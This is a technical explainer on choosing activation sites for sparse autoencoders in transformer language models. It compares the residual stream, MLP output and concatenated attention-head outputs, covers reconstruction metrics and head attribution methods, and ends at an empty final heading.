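# Where to Train Sparse Autoencoders in a Transformer: Sites, Layers and Multi-Layer Dictionaries

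## Where in a transformer can a sparse autoencoder be trained?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as sparse combinations of learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, use SAEs mostly on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

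Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons are poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition. A network can represent more features (concepts or properties of the text) than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in activation space and only a few features are active at once. SAEs try to recover those directions from the activations alone.

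Researchers train an SAE on vectors they collect while the language model processes text. A transformer produces many vectors for each token at each layer, so they must first pick an activation site, meaning a layer and a type of vector.

### One token through one block

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 Small, an old and well-studied OpenAI model, this vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 blocks, each with an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. Each sublayer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own sum.

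Attention is the only part of the block that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and for the token at position $i$ each head does the following:

1. It multiplies the residual vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. In GPT-2 Small each has 64 entries.
2. It takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of every position $j$ up to and including $i$, scales the results, and turns them into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. A large weight means that token $i$ "attends" to token $j$.
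3. It averages the values with those weights: $z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$.

Joining the outputs of all 12 heads end to end gives a vector of 12 × 64 = 768 entries, the concatenated head outputs, or $z$ for short. A learned output matrix $W_O$ then maps $z$ to the attention output, the vector that the sublayer adds to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each head $h$ its own slice of the matrix and adding up the results:

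$$W_O z = \sum_h W_O^h z^h$$

The two forms are equal, but only $z$ keeps the heads separate, which matters for dictionaries. The first 64 entries of $z$ belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on. In $W_O z$, the heads all contribute to the same 768 entries, so you can't tell from the vector alone which head contributed what.

The MLP works on each position separately. One matrix expands the 768 entries into 3,072 hidden neurons, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and another matrix shrinks the result back to the 768-entry MLP output, which is added to the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder can be trained on either the hidden neurons or the output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain that the neuron-by-neuron function gives the hidden layer a privileged basis, which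 means individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful on their own. The residual stream has no such basis, because one could rotate it, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore little reason to expect any single entry of a residual vector to be meaningful.

### The accumulated sum and the single contribution

Write $x^0$ for the embedding, and $a^k$ and $m^k$ for the attention output and MLP output of block $k$, counting blocks from 1. Then the residual stream after block $l$ is

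$$x^l = x^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left(a^k + m^k\right)$$

This equation shows the main difference between sites. A dictionary is the full set of directions that one SAE learns. A residual stream dictionary is trained on the left-hand side, which is everything the model has accumulated so far, while an MLP or attention dictionary is trained on a single term from the right-hand side, which is one sublayer's contribution.

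Suppose the MLP in block 2 adds a feature such as "this passage is in French" to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. If none does, the training data for a residual dictionary at block 8 includes the French direction, and the dictionary can learn a latent for it (a learned unit with its own direction and activation). An MLP dictionary at block 8 will have such a latent only if that block's MLP adds something about French. A French latent in the residual dictionary therefore shows that the information is available at block 8, while one in the MLP dictionary is evidence about what block 8 did.

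Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space in the residual stream by adding the negative of what is already there. This deletion is easier to see in the sublayer's output, which contains the erasing vector, than in the residual stream afterwards, which just contains less of the feature.

The residual stream also has far fewer entries than there are neurons communicating through it. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 hidden neurons across its 12 blocks, 48 times the number of entries in its stream. Elhage and colleagues call such vectors "bottleneck activations" and expected them to be unusually hard to interpret. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) note in *Gemma Scope* that a single contribution to the stream tends to be small relative to the sum. A dictionary trained on the residual stream may therefore fit the sum well but the latest sublayer's output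 badly, since an error that is small relative to the whole stream can be large relative to that output.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The SAE itself is the same at every site. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, encodes it as $M$ latent activations, where $M$ is usually much larger than $n$, and decodes those back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

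The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions. If only 20 entries of $f(x)$ are above zero, the reconstruction is a weighted sum of 20 directions plus a constant. Training usually minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where the squared error rewards a faithful copy, $S$ penalises the use of many latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two.

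The function $\sigma$ decides which latents count as active, and three versions of it recur in the literature:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the early SAEs paired it with an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest values for each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty at all.
- JumpReLU keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold for that latent and zeroes it otherwise.

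*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains why the threshold helps. Suppose a latent's value before the activation function is around 2.0 when its feature is present and around 0.3, from interference, when the feature is absent. ReLU lets the 0.3 through, so the latent fires when it should not. Lowering the bias by 0.3 fixes that but turns every 2.0 into 1.7, which makes the reconstruction too weak. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 sets the 0.3 to 0 and leaves the 2.0 unchanged. The L1 penalty causes a similar shrinkage because it penalises the size of an activation as well as its presence. JumpReLU SAEs avoid this by penalising the number of active latents directly. That number changes in jumps, so it provides no usable gradient for the threshold, and the method trains the threshold with an estimated gradient instead.

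Lieberum and colleagues report that raw activation norms can vary over several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so the same coefficient $\lambda$ would impose a harsh sparsity penalty at one site and a negligible one at another. They divide the activations at each site by a fixed number to make the mean squared norm 1 before reusing their settings across sites.

### How researchers score a dictionary

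The standard measure of sparsity is **L0**, the average number of latents active per token. For a given training method and dictionary size, a lower L0 normally means a worse reconstruction, so a fidelity score is hard to interpret without the L0. Researchers usually train several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ and compare whole curves of fidelity against L0.

**Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU)** measures fidelity to the vector itself. It divides the reconstruction error by the error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

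$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

A perfect dictionary has an FVU of 0, and one that always outputs the mean has an FVU of 1. But FVU counts an error in a direction the model doesn't use as much as an equally large error in a direction it depends on.

**Delta loss** addresses that by running the model on text, with the SAE's reconstruction replacing the real activation at the chosen site. It is the resulting rise in the model's cross-entropy, a prediction loss that is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability.

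**Loss recovered** puts that rise on a percentage scale. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

$$1 - \frac{\text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x)}{\text{CE}(0) - \text{CE}(x)}$$

where $\text{CE}(x)$ is the loss of the untouched model, $\text{CE}(\hat{x})$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $\text{CE}(0)$ the loss when zeros replace the activation. If the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.2 with the SAE and to 5.0 with zeros, then delta loss is 0.2 and loss recovered is 90%. The denominator depends on how much damage the zeros do, which varies a lot by site, so percentages from different sites are not directly comparable.

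**Dead latents** never activate over a large sample of tokens. They take up memory and contribute nothing, so a dictionary with many of them is effectively smaller than its nominal size. The sample size is a convention. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which introduced TopK SAEs for language models, uses 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. TopK training usually adds an auxiliary loss to address the same problem.

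None of these numbers is enough to show whether a dictionary is good. Lieberum and colleagues say the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality.

### Counting the sites in GPT-2 Small

TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the guide to a widely used interpretability library, prints the shape of every activation in one block of GPT-2 Small. Leaving out bookkeeping values, the vectors available at each token are these:

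| Vector | Entries per token | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the block | 768 | Embedding plus all earlier contributions |
| Normalised input to attention | 768 | The same, rescaled |
| Queries, keys, values | 768 each (12 × 64) | Inputs to the heads' averaging step |
| Concatenated head outputs, $z$ | 768 (12 × 64) | Each head's result, still separate |
| Attention output, $W_O z$ | 768 | The attention sublayer's contribution |
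| Residual stream between the sublayers | 768 | The sum so far, attention included |
| Normalised input to the MLP | 768 | The same, rescaled |
| Hidden neurons, before and after the nonlinearity | 3,072 each | The MLP's intermediate values |
| MLP output | 768 | The MLP sublayer's contribution |

That makes 12 vectors per block. The stream leaving one block is the stream entering the next, so it counts only once. Twelve blocks have 144 sites, and the final residual vector brings the total to 145. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are not on the list because they do not form a vector of fixed width. There is one weight for every pair of positions, so their number grows with the length of the text.

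Most researchers have settled on three sites per layer: $z$, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. Covering these sites in every layer of GPT-2 Small takes 36 dictionaries. A dictionary with 16,384 latents on a 768-entry vector has about 25 million parameters, so the full set would have roughly 900 million, more than ten times the 85 million that TransformerLens lists for the model.

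Nearly every vector in the table is 768 wide, so a training script will run without an error on the wrong one. Hook names are sometimes ambiguous. *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the newer TransformerLens reference page, lists the same hook name, `attn.hook_out`, for the residual stream after attention and for the attention output, although the first is the accumulated sum and the second is only one contribution to it. "Layer 8" can be ambiguous too, since some authors mean the stream entering a block and others the stream leaving it, and many count from zero.

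### Normalisation adds further choices

The table has "normalised" rows because GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to the residual stream before each sublayer. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. A dictionary can be trained on the vector before or after this step. The raw vector is the sum in the equation above. The normalised vector is closer to what the sublayer works with, but it loses the information about the original vector's length.

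Gemma 2 models have more of these normalisation steps. They use RMSNorm, which rescales without subtracting the mean, at both the start and the end of each sublayer. "The MLP output" could therefore mean the vector before or after the closing normalisation. Lieberum and colleagues use the vector after it, which is the one added to the residual stream and so the right $m^k$ for the sum. For attention they use $z$, which comes before both $W_O$ and the closing normalisation. The step from $z$ to the attention output is linear in GPT-2 (apart from a constant), but in Gemma 2 it also includes a rescaling that differs from token to token. A $z$ dictionary in Gemma 2 is therefore one step further from the vector that later layers receive.

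### How practice began

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 hidden MLP neurons of a one-block transformer. They chose this site because Elhage and colleagues had already analysed a one-layer attention-only model, but their method had not worked on MLPs. The training data was 8 billion activation vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and Bricken and colleagues studied one with 4,096 in detail. These SAEs reconstruct the neuron activations before the matrix that produces the MLP output, so they are not what later work calls MLP-output SAEs. Bricken and colleagues also briefly mention that the same decomposition could apply to the residual stream, or to the keys, queries and outputs of attention heads.

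In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open research models with streams 512 and 1,024 entries wide. Their SAEs used tied weights, meaning that the decoder was the transpose of the encoder matrix. This did no harm on residual data, but they observed some loss of performance on MLP data. This is weak early evidence that a training method that suits one site may not suit another, so an apparent difference between two sites could come from the method. They also cite Yun and colleagues (2021), who had applied sparse dictionary learning to all of a model's residual layers at once, so the multi-layer idea is older than the recent work on SAEs.

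In 2024, Kissane and colleagues extended SAEs to attention, training them on $z$ in several models, including one SAE for every layer of GPT-2 Small. They chose $z$ over the attention output so they could trace latents back to heads. A month later, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared training methods at all three of the now-standard sites in Gemma 2 9B, though only at layers 9, 20 and 31.

Gemma Scope then provided SAEs at all three sites in every layer of the 2B and 9B models. Before that, according to Lieberum and colleagues, work on modern models normally used residual-stream SAEs at one layer. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, for the Gemma 3 family (Google DeepMind, 2025; McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). It covers the same three sites and adds other kinds of models, including transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, and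 crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers together.

Some work still uses a single site. For example, the Gemma experiments in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) use only the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

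## At which site is reconstruction easiest, and how can sites be compared?

Most single-site work uses the residual stream, but replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction harms the language model's predictions most at that site. Lieberum and colleagues measured this with the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the middle of each model. They ran the models on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and plotted delta loss and FVU against L0. Delta loss was consistently higher for residual SAEs than for MLP-output or $z$ SAEs, although FVU was roughly the same at all three sites.

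No site is clearly easier than the others for copying the vector, but the sublayer sites make it easier to leave the model's predictions intact.

McDougall and colleagues report the same two findings for Gemma 3 in Gemma Scope 2. Their evidence is limited because the plot they cite covers only residual SAEs on the 1B model, not the other two sites.

### Equal FVU, unequal damage

Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that the gap comes from the size of the vectors. FVU is a relative error, so the same FVU means a larger absolute error on a larger vector. Suppose that a typical residual vector has norm 10 after subtracting the mean, that a typical sublayer output has norm 2, and that both SAEs have an FVU of 0.2:

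- The residual SAE leaves a squared error of 0.2 × 10² = 20.
- The sublayer SAE leaves a squared error of 0.2 × 2² = 0.8.

Both errors end up in the same place, because the model adds the sublayer's output to the residual stream. Later layers therefore receive a stream that is off by 20 in one case and by 0.8 in the other, a factor of 25. To disturb the stream as little as the sublayer SAE does, the residual SAE would need an FVU of 0.008, which means explaining 99.2% of the variance. (For $z$ the comparison is less direct, since the error doesn't reach the stream unchanged.)

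The two SAEs also replace very different amounts of computation. The residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, counting from zero, is the sum of the embedding and 26 sublayer outputs. A residual SAE replaces the whole sum at every position, so later layers receive the earlier layers' output only through the reconstruction. An MLP SAE replaces only one of the 26 sublayer outputs.

The arithmetic gives the size of the error, but not how much later layers depend on the directions it lies in. Lieberum and colleagues don't test their conjecture directly, but one could do so by plotting delta loss against squared error in the stream for all three sites and checking whether the curves coincide.

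An older set of dictionaries fits the explanation well. Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller trained SAEs with 32,768 latents at every layer of Pythia-70M, on residual vectors, MLP outputs and attention outputs (after $W_O$). They list the results in the documentation of their *dictionary_learning* library, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. These are the figures for layer 3, with a last column calculated from the two before it:

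| Site | Variance explained | L0 | Delta loss | Loss recovered | Implied loss increase from deleting the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 89% | 169 | 0.03 | 93% | about 0.4 |
| MLP output | 88% | 160 | 0.12 | 94% | about 2 |
| Residual stream | 96% | 68 | 0.58 | 95% | about 12 |

The residual SAE leaves 4% of the variance unexplained and the attention SAE leaves 11%, yet the residual SAE's delta loss is 19 times as large. The residual SAE uses fewer than half as many latents per token, which probably accounts for some of the difference. But in all six layers, attention has the lowest delta loss, followed by the MLP and then the residual stream.

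### Loss recovered depends on what deletion costs

The table also shows that loss recovered can be badly misleading when comparing sites. The residual SAE scores highest on this metric, even though it raises the model's loss by far the most. This happens because the metric divides by the increase in loss from deleting the site, which is enormous for the residual stream.

A public example comes from Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, an evaluation page for one of the Gemma Scope residual SAEs at layer 12. The model's loss is 2.94 normally, 3.05 with the SAE in place, and 12.44 when the evaluation deletes the activations. The score is therefore

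$$1 - \frac{3.05 - 2.94}{12.44 - 2.94} = 1 - \frac{0.11}{9.50} \approx 0.99$$

The 12.44 is almost exactly the loss of a model that gives every token in Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 the same probability, which is ln 256,000 ≈ 12.45. With a baseline this poor, nearly any SAE scores well. One that raised the loss by 0.95, to 3.89, would still score 0.90. This SAE scores 0.99 but explains only 75% of the variance in the activations.

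Deleting a less important site, such as an attention sublayer, might raise the loss by only 0.2. An SAE there with the same delta loss of 0.11 would score 1 − 0.11/0.2 = 45%, and would need a delta loss of about 0.002 to reach 99%.

Delta loss has the opposite weakness, because it makes unimportant sites look easy to reconstruct. In the attention example, an "SAE" that always output zeros would have a delta loss of 0.2, below the 0.58 of the Pythia residual SAE, despite capturing nothing. Its loss recovered would correctly be zero. Researchers therefore need both metrics, along with the increase in loss from deleting the site's output, to tell a good reconstruction from a site that the model barely uses.

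The ranking of sites by loss recovered changes between layers. In the Pythia results, the residual SAE is first or joint first in four of the six layers and last in the other two, but its delta loss is the highest in every layer.

### Llama Scope

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Gemma Scope. It trained 256 dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 32 layers. Each layer has SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output (after $W_O$) and the MLP output, plus a transcoder, each in two sizes of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. The paper reports that residual SAEs generally do better than the others on L0, explained variance and delta loss.

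Their plots contradict the claim about delta loss. For the narrower dictionaries, the delta-loss axis runs from about 0.001 to 0.01 for attention, from 0.02 to 0.2 for the MLP, and from 0.05 to 2 for the residual stream. The sites rank in the same order as in Pythia-70M, with attention lowest by a wide margin. L0 isn't very informative about the sites either, because most of the comparison concerns TopK SAEs, where L0 is a training setting (50 latents per token in the residual SAEs that He and colleagues describe).

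The claim about explained variance may be right, but it rests on an unusual formula. He and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared norm of the vector itself, without subtracting the mean first:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x \rVert_2^2}$$

By this formula, an SAE gets credit for reproducing the average activation, which it can do with its bias alone. In the Neuronpedia example, the reconstruction is 0.92 times as long as the original vector and has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with it. The squared error is therefore roughly 1 + 0.92² − 2 × 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.15 of the squared norm, so the same SAE would score about 0.85 under the Llama Scope formula instead of 0.75. Scores would rise most at sites whose activations have a large mean, which could include the residual stream.

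He et al. suggest that cross-layer superposition explains the advantage they see. On this account, a model can build a feature across several layers, so any one sublayer's output contains only a small part of it, and these fragments act as noise when an SAE trains on that output. This could make sublayer outputs harder to reconstruct relative to their size, and it is compatible with their low delta loss. Any such effect is probably small in Gemma 2, since mean-centred FVU barely differs between sites in the Gemma Scope results.

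### Error by token position

All these figures are averages over whole sequences, and the error varies with position in a way that depends on the site. Lieberum and colleagues plotted reconstruction loss by position for SAEs with 131,000 latents at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, using the same sparsity coefficient for each. At all three sites the error is close to zero at the start and rises quickly over the first few tokens. After that the curves differ:

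- For attention, the error continues to rise but is essentially flat after 100 tokens.
- For the MLP, it peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly.
- For the residual stream, it rises throughout and levels off more gradually than for attention.

Other layers, widths and sparsity settings gave similar curves. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that attention is most useful for tracking long-range dependencies, which matter more when there is a lot of earlier text. MLPs do a lot of local processing, such as recognising short word sequences, which needs little context.

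This is plausible, but the curves show raw error, which could rise because the activations get larger or more varied, even if the dictionary isn't getting worse. At the second or third token there are few possible contexts, so an attention sublayer has few distinct outputs. Dividing the error at each position by the variance at that position would separate the two explanations. Delta loss by position is too noisy to settle the matter, though it seems slightly lower for the first few tokens, particularly with residual SAEs.

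The length of the test sequences affects comparisons between sites. The first ten tokens make up 1% of a 1,024-token sequence but almost a third of a 32-token one. A test on short sequences would measure attention SAEs before their error levels off and MLP SAEs when their error is near its highest, so attention would look better than it does on long text.

An SAE can also reconstruct less accurately when text is much longer than its training sequences. He and colleagues tested a layer-15 residual SAE, trained on 1,024-token sequences, on documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, its error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55.

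### Early trouble with MLPs

In 2023 the evidence seemed to favour the residual stream much more clearly. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that their training methods were best suited to it, after mixed results with MLPs. Many latents in their MLP dictionaries never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as the MLP had neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough for automated interpretation, which left fewer usable latents than neurons when the aim was to have more. The early layers were an exception, and using separate weights for the encoder and decoder kept more latents active.

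Two informal posts from the same period suggest the same conclusion. *Tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small LM* describes a dictionary for one MLP in Pythia-70M. Its follow-up, *Really strong features found in residual stream*, reports more than 3,000 features in the residual stream, though it had no baselines yet.

But "MLP" in this early work meant the hidden neurons, not the MLP output. Cunningham and colleagues refer to the MLP's intermediate layers and compare the number of latents with the number of neurons, and the first of the two posts specifies activations after the nonlinearity. In Pythia-70M the hidden layer has 2,048 entries and the MLP output has 512, so a dictionary needs four times as many live latents to be overcomplete on the hidden layer as on the output.

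Dictionaries trained on the MLP output did better. *Some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists results for dictionaries with 8,192 latents on the MLP outputs of Pythia-70M. The share of live latents fell from 99.8% in layer 0 to 58% in layer 3. Even 58% is about 4,750 latents, more than nine times the width of the vector. These dictionaries were also trained on more data, about 800 million tokens, whereas Cunningham and colleagues used 5 to 50 million activation vectors. So I don't think the early failures show that MLPs are inherently hard to decompose, though live latents do decline with depth in both sets of results.

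The early residual dictionaries weren't especially faithful either. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) rose from 25 to 40, a delta loss of ln(40/25) ≈ 0.47. Marks and colleagues later measured a delta loss not far from that, 0.55, for their residual SAE after layer 2.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

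Comparisons between sites must use the same model and layer, because differences between layers can be as large as differences between sites. In Pythia-70M, the delta loss of the residual SAEs rises from 0.24 after layer 0 to 0.58 after layer 3.

The test text must also match in content and length. Lieberum and colleagues found that delta loss was lowest on mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a multilingual dataset, probably because the SAEs had trained mostly on English. When He and colleagues moved one residual SAE from the base Llama model to the chat version and tested it on chat data, its delta loss fell from 0.162 to 0.090 at the same L0. They explain that predictions in the new setting are less sensitive to errors, and don't conclude that the SAE suits the chat model better.

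Dictionary size and training data should be equal across the sites being compared. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 131,000 latents and 8 billion tokens at every site when they compared training methods. In Gemma Scope, the SAEs with 16,000 latents trained on 4 billion tokens and most of the wider ones on 8 billion, so comparing a narrow SAE at one site with a wide SAE at another usually changes the amount of data too. Dictionaries of the same size can also differ in how many of their latents are in use. In the Pythia dictionaries, 12 to 20% of attention latents fired at least once in a sample of 8,192 tokens, compared with 22 to 45% of residual latents.

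The training method needs to work reasonably well at each site, and the tied weights used by Cunningham and colleagues did not. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later found that JumpReLU SAEs matched or beat the alternatives at all three sites, so the best method at one site is probably a sensible choice at the others.

Sparsity is harder to equalise, even when whole curves are compared, because L0 counts every active latent equally, however little it affects the output. Lieberum and colleagues weighted each active latent by its estimated effect on the score of the correct next token. They found that the effect spreads more evenly over the latents as L0 rises, most noticeably in residual SAEs. Two SAEs with an L0 of 100 at different sites may therefore differ in how many latents substantially affect the output.

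Finally, the error measures must have the same definition at every site. FVU must be computed with the mean subtracted, and delta loss must be reported alongside the increase in loss from deleting the site, using the same deletion method at every site. Reporting the squared error that each SAE adds to the residual stream would also help, because it puts all sites on one scale.

Even with all of this fixed, a residual SAE replaces far more computation than a sublayer SAE. A closer match for the residual SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B would replace all 26 sublayer outputs up to that point at once, but their errors can then build up from layer to layer.

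## How is a dictionary trained on concatenated attention-head outputs?

Kissane and colleagues trained one dictionary per layer on the concatenated head outputs, $z$. For a single layer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the language model on sequences of 128 tokens and record the output $z^h$ of every head $h$ in the layer, at every token.
2. Join the head outputs end to end, which gives one vector $z$ per token.
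3. Shuffle vectors from many texts in a buffer, so that a training batch doesn't consist of neighbouring and highly correlated tokens.
4. Train an SAE to reconstruct the joined vector, with a ReLU, an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length 1.

Most of their GPT-2 Small dictionaries have 24,576 latents, 32 times the width of $z$, but those for layers 5 and 7 have twice as many. They also trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on the second layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer model built for interpretability research, and on layer 6 of Gemma-2B, one of Google's first-generation Gemma models. Training each dictionary took one night on a single GPU.

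### Why the heads go in together

A feature may be spread over several heads. Suppose a feature shifts one head's output by 0.8 and another's by 0.6. A joint dictionary can capture this with one latent whose direction covers both heads. Two separate dictionaries would each need a latent, and nothing in their training would link the two.

Later work suggests that such spreading is common. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer of Pythia-160M, made up of thousands of small heads that each write along a single direction. Only a few of these heads are active at a time. They counted how many of the original heads were needed to account for 90% of each small head's output. About half of the small heads needed one, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more.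 The small heads are not SAE latents, so these proportions may not carry over exactly.

The alternative is to train one SAE per head. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2 Small in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, and otherwise followed the same setup. They wanted to explain each latent with rules about which earlier tokens a head attends to, which is easier when the latent depends on only one attention pattern. But training per head splits up any feature that several heads produce together. Lieberum and colleagues kept the concatenated outputs for Gemma Scope.

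### Why $z$ and the attention output can give different dictionaries

Kissane and colleagues preferred $z$ because each decoder direction then splits into one slice per head. They expected to find the same features in the attention output, $W_O z$, since it is a linear function of $z$.

Because $W_O$ is linear, a dictionary for $z$ can be converted into one for the attention output if $W_O$ is invertible. One multiplies the decoder directions by $W_O$ and applies $W_O^{-1}$ to the input before encoding, so every latent activates exactly as before. But training at the two sites minimises different errors, so it may produce different dictionaries.

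Let $e = z - \hat{z}$ be the reconstruction error on $z$. The singular value decomposition of $W_O$ gives a set of perpendicular unit directions $v_k$ and the factor $s_k$ by which $W_O$ stretches each one. The squared errors at the two sites are then

$$\lVert e \rVert_2^2 = \sum_k (v_k^\top e)^2, \qquad \lVert W_O e \rVert_2^2 = \sum_k s_k^2\,(v_k^\top e)^2$$

Squared reconstruction error on $z$ weights errors in all directions equally. Measured after $W_O$, an error's contribution also depends on the square of how much $W_O$ stretches it. The two measures agree up to a constant only if $W_O$ stretches all directions equally.

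For example, take two features that never occur together. Each adds a vector of length 1 to $z$, but $W_O$ stretches the first to length 2 and shrinks the second to 0.1. If a latent points in exactly the right direction and has activation $a$, then a feature of length $s$ incurs the loss

$$(s - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

The best activation is $a = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a dictionary trained on $z$ represents both features, each with an activation of 0.8. A dictionary trained on $W_O z$ represents the first with an activation of 1.8 and gives the second an activation of zero, because its length of 0.1 is less than $\lambda/2 = 0.2$. Rescaling the activations by a fixed number wouldn't help, since the first feature would still be 20 times as long as the second.

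Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, express the same relationship in terms of variance. The variance of the attention output along any direction equals the variance of $z$ along a matching direction, times the square of a scaling factor from $W_O$. They also find that $W_O$ is far from uniform in practice and reduces the number of effective dimensions in the heads' output.

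A dictionary can be trained on $z$ or on $W_O z$, and neither is clearly better. A dictionary trained on $z$ may use latents for variation that $W_O$ nearly removes before it reaches the residual stream. Training on $W_O z$ measures errors as they appear in the stream, but mixes the heads. Training on $z$ and measuring the error after $W_O$ would keep each head's slice separate while still measuring errors as they appear in the stream. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope made opposite choices between $z$ and $W_O z$, which could partly explain differences between their attention SAEs.

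### Attributing a latent to heads

Write $d_i$ for the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $d_i^h$ for the slice that belongs to head $h$. Kissane and colleagues define the head's share of the latent as the length of its slice divided by the total length of all slices:

$$\text{share}_{i,h} = \frac{\lVert d_i^h \rVert_2}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_i^j \rVert_2}$$

In a layer with three heads, a latent's direction could have slices of length 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The direction has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The slice lengths sum to 1.4, so the heads' shares are 0.8/1.4 ≈ 57%, 0.6/1.4 ≈ 43% and 0%. In GPT-2 Small, a latent spread evenly over all 12 heads would give each a share of about 8%, a useful baseline for judging whether a share is large.

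The calculation needs only the dictionary's weights, so it is fast enough to run on every latent. Kissane and colleagues call it a proxy for how strongly each head writes the feature. One reason for caution is that it measures length before $W_O$. If $W_O$ halves the length of the first head's slice and leaves the second's unchanged, the lengths that reach the residual stream are 0.4 and 0.6. The shares become 40% and 60%, which reverses the order of the heads.

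### Attributing an activation to heads and tokens

Head shares describe a latent in general. To explain why it activates on a particular token, Kissane and colleagues use **direct feature attribution** (DFA), which works with the encoder instead of the decoder. Before the ReLU, and leaving out biases, a latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder weights $w_i$ with $z$. This splits into one term per head:

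$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = w_i^\top z = \sum_h (w_i^h)^\top z^h$$

Each head's output is itself a weighted average of value vectors. For a latent at position $D$, substituting that average gives

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_{j \le D} \sum_h A^h_{Dj}\,(w_i^h)^\top v^h_j$$

The inner sum is the contribution of the token at position $j$. Suppose only one head matters, and it gives an attention weight of 0.9 to the word "board" and 0.1 to another token. If the dot products of their value vectors with the encoder slice are 5 and −2, then "board" contributes 4.5 and the other token −0.2, for a total of 4.3.

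DFA doesn't require a dictionary trained on $z$. The attention output is also a sum over heads and positions, so the same split works there, and He and colleagues write it out in their paper on sparse attention heads. However, the decoder directions of a dictionary trained on the attention output can't be sliced by head.

DFA treats the attention weights $A$ as fixed, so it can show that a head moved information from "board" but not why the head attended to "board". Kissane and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Friedman and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier methods for tracing circuits through SAE latents. Friedman and colleagues' rules include the query and key side. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, DFA identifies the word "If", while their method also finds that the head attends to "If" when the current token is "then".

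### Following the attribution back through the model

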